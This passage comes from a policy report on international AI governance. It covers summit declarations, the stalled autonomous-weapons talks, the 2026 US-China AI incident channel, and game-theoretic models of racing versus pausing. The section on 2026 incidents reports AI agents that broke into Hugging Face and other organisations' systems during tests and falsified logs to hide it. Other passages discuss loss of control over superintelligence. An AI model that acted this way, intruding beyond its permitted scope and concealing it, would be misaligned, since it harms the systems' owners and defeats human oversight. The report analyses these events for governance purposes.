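| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | About 35 of more than 80 states present | Not binding | United States, China |
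| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Nearly 90 states and organisations | Not binding | No leading AI state |

Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, states took only eleven months to agree on the Bletchley Declaration. After Sputnik, they took six years to reach their first agreement on outer space. But the Bletchley signatories agreed only that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together, and the declaration did not require any government to stop or change anything.

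The one treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. States that join the treaty must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence and gives each state a good deal of choice over how to deal with private companies.

Until 2024, the country missing from the signatories was usually China, and since then it has usually been the United States. The Paris text was no more demanding than the Seoul one, which the United States had supported nine months earlier under a different president. In Paris the new vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. So a missing signature may depend more on who is in office or who is hosting the summit than on the text. A signature is also weak evidence of support for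 a norm if the next government won't sign a similar text.

Many of these commitments also fail Jurkovich's test, because nobody could point to a violator of the principle that AI should be trustworthy. The UNESCO recommendation is more specific in places. It rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, joined in adopting it. China's adoption looks like norm signalling, although a government could argue that its own system doesn't count as mass surveillance.

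Support for the summits on military AI has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number, without China, endorsed a longer text in Seoul in 2024. About 35 endorsed the declaration at A Coruña, in Spain, which covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Strained relations between Washington and its allies also made some delegations reluctant to sign.

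China still supports the idea of rules, at least in words. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. The statement also covered dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that chip factories depend on, so Beijing had other reasons to want a friendly meeting.

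### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2025

The longest-running negotiation about AI concerns autonomous weapons. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent investigator on unlawful killings, recommended that states agree on rules for robots that could choose whom to kill, and stop developing and deploying them until then. Campaigners launched an international coalition for a ban the same month. That November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states had banned blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

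States discussed autonomous weapons informally for three years, then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can hold a machine to account. The principles did not rule out any weapon. At the 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States and others refused, and the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

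Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. In December the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the urgency of the problem, with the United States in favour and Russia against. Two years later the United States voted with Russia against a similar resolution. These votes put pressure on the holdouts but are not binding.

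Meanwhile the experts worked on a two-tier text. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that they could never use lawfully, such as those whose effects nobody can predict or control. They would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long the weapons could operate and what kinds of target they could attack.

One argument for binding rules is that a commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it will attack can't judge whether the attack is lawful, and may escape blame if it isn't. The Red Cross also objects in principle to a machine deciding to kill a person, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Another argument comes from Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who told NPR that individuals and criminals can easily buy such weapons or even build them, as Mother Jones (2026) reported.

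Russia argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient, that states have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and that new rules could hinder useful technology. American officials have argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. India has worried that a treaty would widen the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its later definition covers only lethal weapons that nobody can switch off, that learn in unexpected ways and that attack indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would require very little restraint.

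The opponents are right that a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful in most uses. But existing law leaves open how much a human must know about a particular strike before launching the weapon, which is the question armies now face in practice. Armies have a strong military reason to avoid a strict answer, because a drone that guides itself at the end of its flight can still hit its target when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot.

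### The review conference of November 2026

The experts adopted a report in September 2026, and a review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and followed the talks closely, describes the report as heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the conference agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

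To win over Russia and the United States, the majority gave up more and more of that proposal over the following days. The table follows the wording in Løvold's account.

| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
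| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the convention is already a framework to which states attach protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The last compromise removed the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions.

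The experts now have two more years, and the instrument they draft could be binding, voluntary or a mixture. Any member can still block a protocol at the end. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries present had pushed for binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Max Tegmark, also of the Future of Life Institute, called the result an "empty agreement".

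There has been some progress, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself, after working since 2023 only on "elements" of a possible one. But the change matters only if Russia and the United States later accept something they refused in November, and neither gave any sign that it would.

Thirteen years have passed since the first proposal, one year more than the blinding-laser protocol took from first proposal to entry into force. As with landmines in 1995, the consensus rule mattered because armies valued the weapons. If the experts finish on time in 2028 and states accept a binding text, ratification will probably still take a few years.

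### What armies did in the meantime

Armies have used AI in war without waiting for the outcome of the talks. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a link to their operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, though it gave no proof that the drones had chosen their own targets. Mother Jones reports that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI takes control of many drones for the last 500 metres of their approach. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, the Pentagon has used AI-powered weapons as well as general-purpose tools such as Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

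A November UN report attributed more than 80% of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure covers all drones and doesn't show how many people a machine selected as targets.

Most of these systems would fall outside a narrow ban. A program that suggests targets isn't a weapon, and a human has usually picked the target before a drone guides itself over the last 500 metres. But if an officer approves hundreds of suggestions a day with a few seconds for each, there may be little practical difference between suggesting targets and choosing them. Delegates in Geneva disagree over where autonomy begins partly because a definition that included these systems would affect weapons their armies already use.

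### Did the 2026 incidents act as a focusing event?

The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

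The July attack was a reasonable candidate for a focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was sudden, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that much worse could happen. Policymakers and the public also learned of it at about the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, although OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out. But nobody died, and a falsified log is less frightening than a burning reactor. Repeated incidents may have mattered more than any single one, as DeLeo and colleagues found with disasters.

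The political response came mostly in September. Employees of AI companies wrote a public letter, and twenty states and the European Union jointly called for action. On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. Two days later the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

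A lot happened in these two and a half months, but very little of it was binding. The Security Council heard a warning but, unlike in September 2001, gave no orders. The accord is so far a voluntary, domestic arrangement between companies and one government, though it could become the model for an international norm if other governments asked for the same promises.

Chance and earlier plans also explain part of the response. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying then that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Someone who started with the September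 announcement and looked back for a cause would find the July attack but miss the May summit.

The incidents probably changed what the two governments talked about. Shortly before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to warn each other of dangers, including out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Cyberattacks by such groups had been on the agenda in May, but Bessent's account then did not mention out-of-control agents, a danger that the incident channel was suited to address. This evidence suggests that the incidents added an item to talks that were already going to happen.

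The alarm had no visible effect on the autonomous weapons negotiations. The expert group weakened its report in September, when the alarm was at its height, and the review conference weakened its mandate two months later. The incidents showed that AI systems could do harm nobody had asked for, which is one of the main arguments for a treaty, yet Russia didn't change its position. The reason may be that a hacking test that goes wrong seems to have little to do with drones on a battlefield.

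### The US–China channel and the November exchange

Washington and Beijing held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to controls on chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the two sides had expected different conversations. The two presidents reached the agreement on nuclear weapons that November.

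The new dialogue has more senior leadership. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led its first meeting in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. This gives the AI talks a regular timetable and the attention of powerful officials. It also puts them next to the dispute over chips, which makes it tempting for either side to trade concessions on AI for concessions on chips, or the reverse. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such bargain.

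Both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words, though the White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange by November, while Beijing promised it in November. Arab48 notes that the White House did not explain who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would require its use.

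Whether a channel is worth having depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn a rival about incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo suggests an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the Hugging Face attack might not have required a warning.

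A channel is also useless if each side fears what its own warnings will reveal. A government that reports a runaway agent tells its rival something about what its companies can build and how badly they control it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. This is a small version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, except that here each state decides for itself what to disclose.

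On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a group of China specialists in New York, that the two countries were establishing the channel. He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. No account of that session seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place, and no result is known. The two countries may have met quietly, but they had advertised the meeting for two months.

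After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If both governments meant it, the understanding would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

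It is hard to know whether Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as reporting that Xi told Trump they should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This remark is much more general and doesn't mention armies. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

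The terms don't specify how much human involvement they require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If a general approved an attack at dawn and five hundred drones then chose their own targets for the rest of the day, a human would have been involved in the decision. On the loosest reading, that would satisfy the commitment both countries made. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, whatever they are. He said the Chinese army wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

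The timing was also awkward, because Bessent gave his interview on Friday 20 November, the day before American and Russian diplomats finished weakening the text in Geneva. A government can, without strict contradiction, favour human control and still oppose a treaty about it. But a spoken understanding leaves each side to judge its own conduct, while a protocol would let more than a hundred other states judge it as well. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

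The US and China continued to compete over chips around the time of the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 4 December, a Chinese spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News, *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami (Lianhe Zaobao, *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*).

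### How the episode fits the conditions for a quick agreement

One of Chatham House's four conditions, equal harm, was missing. The best-known victims were American and Australian, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has described comparable damage in China. The danger is shared more evenly than the harm, because an agent that escapes from a test in China or the United States could break into systems in the other country.

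The second condition, a capable institution, was mostly missing as well. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors, a legal staff and conventions already drafted after an earlier accident. The UN's new scientific panel can assess evidence but can't investigate companies, and the United States voted against appointing its members. The two governments relied instead on a mechanism they had built for tariffs.

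They shared some understanding of the problem, since both were willing to discuss agents that escape control, but they didn't agree on where the danger comes from. In the interview that Frudd reports, Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This was an odd claim, since agents built on American models had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. A government with this view will see the technology more as a defence against the problem than as a source of it.

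Only concentrated authority was clearly present as a condition, because two presidents could settle a bilateral matter themselves. They used it sparingly. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, though he told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel covered by VOA that the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

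A weak agreement is about what Chatham House would predict when one condition is met and three are partly or wholly absent. It is also what we would expect from the Chernobyl case, since duties this light give nobody much reason to resist. The 1986 conventions went further, though, by requiring states to give warnings. The September announcement came faster, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but it included no duty to warn.

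American and Chinese commentators' favorite comparison for the AI channel is the Moscow–Washington hotline, and it is unflattering. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August. Nearly seven weeks after announcing the AI channel, Bessent still described it as something the United States and China were setting up. A teletype link is admittedly simpler, because everyone in 1963 knew which emergencies it was for.

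### Where each norm stands

The table places the main norms in Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle. The placements are judgements, since there is no agreed measure for any stage.

| Norm | Words | Behaviour | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States should make AI respect human rights and safety | Almost every state | Some new laws, alongside mass surveillance | Cascade, in words only |
| States should keep humans in control of nuclear use | United States, China, Britain and France | No state is known to have done otherwise | Emergence |
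| States should use military AI responsibly | About 60 states in 2023, about 35 in 2026 | Armies use AI more widely | Emergence, losing ground |
| States should limit autonomous weapons by law | A large majority of states | More use, by more armies | Emergence, blocked short of a treaty |
| States should have advanced models tested before release | Many summit texts, with a US–China exchange planned | Several governments test models, mostly with companies' consent | Emergence |
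| States should warn each other of AI incidents | United States and China | No known warning through the channel | Earliest emergence |

The autonomous weapons case counts against using a simple head count to find the tipping point. A third of all states is about 64, and far more have voted for action or asked for binding rules, so by the rule of thumb a cascade should have started years ago. In a sense it has, because most governments without such weapons now say they want a treaty. But the states that build the weapons are critical to the norm, and more signatures from countries without them don't change the positions of the states that build them.

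Human control over nuclear weapons shows the opposite problem. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed it, but doing so required no sacrifice, because no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. Goldsmith and Posner would call this a coincidence of interest, which needs no norm to explain it. The commitment would begin to matter if a state feared that its leaders could not respond in time to a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built a system that could help launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. Russia, which inherited the system, has not endorsed human control.

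The general principles have had the most traceable effect on law, even though they are not binding. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on the technology, bases its definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. Officials in several other countries have used the same definition. Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to become established in a bureaucracy this way, but so far it is mainly vocabulary that has spread, and governments that share a definition of AI can still disagree completely about what to do with it.

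Testing may be the norm most likely to move from words to practice soon. Government bodies have examined advanced models in Britain since 2023 and in the United States since 2024, and companies have mostly cooperated, partly because they want to know what their systems can do. If Washington and Beijing compare testing methods, as Bessent expects, neither will have to give up a weapon or a product. Restraint will be harder when testers find something dangerous in a model that is ahead of the rival country's, and the government has to decide whether to let the company release it.

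## Do the leading AI states have an interest in holding back?

Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 requires either of them to slow down, and they may not want to. Whether holding back is in their interest depends largely on whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

The debate is mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that most critics call such a ban unworkable rather than undesirable. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted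 that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a superintelligent system might find an enemy's missile submarines or build a defence that no missile could get through. An enemy that could no longer retaliate would have to accept the winner's terms, so coming second would be a disaster.

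In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that racing to develop AI is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. A state that races takes the lead if its rival holds back, and avoids falling permanently behind if its rival races too. Dasdan considers AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for three reasons. An army that gives up gas can still use explosives, but AI has no substitute. Giving up AI would also hurt the economy, because the army and the economy use the same models, whereas giving up nuclear weapons doesn't make a country's factories less productive. Finally, leading in AI brings a country prestige, while developing a new chemical weapon would bring it disgrace.

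An agreement would also be difficult to verify. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Vaynman and Andrew Coe described.

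Sarah Kreps gives a less familiar argument for speed in the same collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period and make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage replies that the danger is haste, which leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which rivals in a close race have little reason to provide.

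The strongest argument for racing is that AI has no substitute, whereas governments agreed to the ozone and outer space treaties quickly partly because they had alternatives to what they were giving up. Other arguments for racing are weaker. Dasdan calls verification impossible because software is easy to copy and hide, but training the largest models requires enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Dasdan also says that AI is becoming cheap to develop, citing the efficient models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. If rivals can catch up that cheaply, the first state to arrive may not keep its lead for long, which makes winning less valuable.

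Even Dasdan thinks that all the competitors would be better off if everyone slowed down, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions as supporters of racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a government should want to avoid the race.

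The first reason to hold back is the risk of war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have grounds to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it might win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. Such a large project would be very hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

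The second reason is that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat every army on Earth could also defeat the army of the country that made it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or disrupt slower progress. A sudden jump would also give engineers the least time to learn how to control the system.

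Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. So even if the United States won the race to protect its democracy, it might lose that democracy as a result.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other side gets 0. (This follows their text; their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and *p* + 1 from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. In this report's first trust game, *p* had to be above 50%. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think verification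 could be far from perfect and still be enough.

However, another of their examples requires much more confidence. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. That calculation leaves out the risk of war, and adding it would lower the required confidence. Still, the two countries could need anywhere from very little trust to a great deal, depending on numbers nobody has measured.

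Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to governments that expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence, because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from computer networks. If he is right, a country has less to fear from coming second, and its rival has less reason to attack its data centres. A government might then keep developing AGI for ordinary economic reasons, which the argument doesn't address.

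They reply that states can ban superintelligence without giving up useful AI, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian development. This seems optimistic. Companies now sell their most advanced general-purpose models to the public, so the same training run can both serve customers and bring superintelligence closer.

### When would a pause pay?

Roussel and colleagues trace the modelling of AI races to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. In that model, knowing more about a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous. A 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon also includes the profits states earn during the race and their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Roussel and colleagues add the option of a moratorium and allow for a catastrophe much worse than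 losing the race.

Two states each choose, once, to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far one state is ahead | Varies, from 0 upwards |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much worse a safe loss is than a safe win | 1, meaning the winner takes everything |
| Cost of lost control, *C* | How bad a catastrophe is, if a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
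| Uncertainty, σ | How far luck can overcome a lead | 0.1 |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both sides, while a state that pauses and later wins has no chance of causing one. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 in the main case.

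Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the rival pauses. If this state pauses too, it has a 50% chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.5. If it races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.695 − 0.123*C*.

Pausing is at least as good as racing when *C*, the ratio of the drop from losing to catastrophe to the drop from winning to losing, is at least 1.59. If the rival races instead, the same method gives a threshold of 8.86, because a state that pauses then has only an 18% chance of winning.

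Both states race when *C* is low, and both pause when it is high. In between, evenly matched states play a trust game, but if one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. The table applies the appendix formulas to evenly matched rivals and to a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Cost of lost control, *C* | Evenly matched rivals | One clear leader |
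|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Trust game | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader can risk pausing because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion" because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity.

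The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change. These figures are again for evenly matched rivals:

| Assumptions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 5% risk of catastrophe | 2.93 | 5.16 |

Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as permanent loss of control, although median estimates for human extinction were around 5%. Neither figure measures how much riskier a race would be than a pause, which is what the model needs. The model also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk and has no downsides, which makes pausing look better than it probably is.

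The model also assumes that one state ends up with superintelligence even if both pause, because the two chances of winning always add up to 100%. If a government considered defeat and catastrophe equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, *C* would be 0 and the government would race. Katzke and Futerman can still recommend restraint to such a government because they have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence.

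The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. None of this affects the algebra, which anyone can check. It shows that a selfish state could choose to pause, but whether real governments would depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

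Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite the experts' 2023 warnings, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, the Bletchley Declaration, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the United States then refused to sign the Paris statement. Public concern may well be growing, but American policy has not moved steadily in the same direction.

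### Why a pause might run out of time

Even if the United States and China both wanted a pause, each would need to know that it could respond to cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause like one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the group's plan, the two countries would freeze AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

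In Gan's analysis, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. During a pause, the gap in ability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. After a year of honest compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

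Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that window. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a successful secret breakout, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that inspectors catch cheating in time gets only 1.0, because its rival resumes the race.

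If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance that it stays hidden for *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay when

1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so the countries will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits are compatible only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and the planned three-year pause is then no longer worthwhile.

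If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough, and a pause is supportable until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, though the agreement hasn't failed, because too little of the three years remains for a country that cheated to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause, because they need a window of 13.8 months and never have one that long.

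Gan's standard of deterrence is weaker than a government might want. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance that inspectors catch a breakout in time is enough to make cheating a bad bet. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, and each would pay more than three times what it gains from the pause. Gan's standard would do little to reassure a government that worries about an irrational rival or thinks it may have misjudged the rival's payoffs.

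The dates depend on many assumptions. Gan reports what happens to the 18.9 months when some of them change:

| Assumption in the main example | Alternative | Last month a pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| The leader can restart at once | Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every six months | It doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has much less computing power | It has as much as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
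| Each country would win half the control in an open race | The leader would win 55% | 10.8 |
| The leader would need 12 months of secret work for a decisive breakout, however long the pause has lasted | That time also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| Each country runs its own safety research | The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

Gan says that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The estimates of the risks, the follower's lag and its catch-up time come largely from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that governments can't renegotiate. The drawbacks of monitoring that Gan counts don't include the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also treats it as a decisive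 loss if the follower overtakes the paused leader, although in the example the leader still reaches the final level of ability first once it restarts.

The exact months are therefore a poor guide to a real treaty. The mechanism is more credible, because cheating gets faster every month if a pause freezes research but lets chips accumulate. It also suggests that governments couldn't judge an agreement's safety by how far one side's model is ahead, since that lead can stay constant while the time to respond shrinks.

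Gan's results also suggest that greater fear of a race can make a pause harder to sustain. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a three-year mutual pause. With those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race. The rival would know this, so a threat to resume racing would not deter it. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less deadly and the threat more believable, and a pause could be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the prospect of a worse catastrophe always strengthens the case for pausing, because each state chooses only once and never has to carry out a threat.

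### What Washington and Beijing say and do

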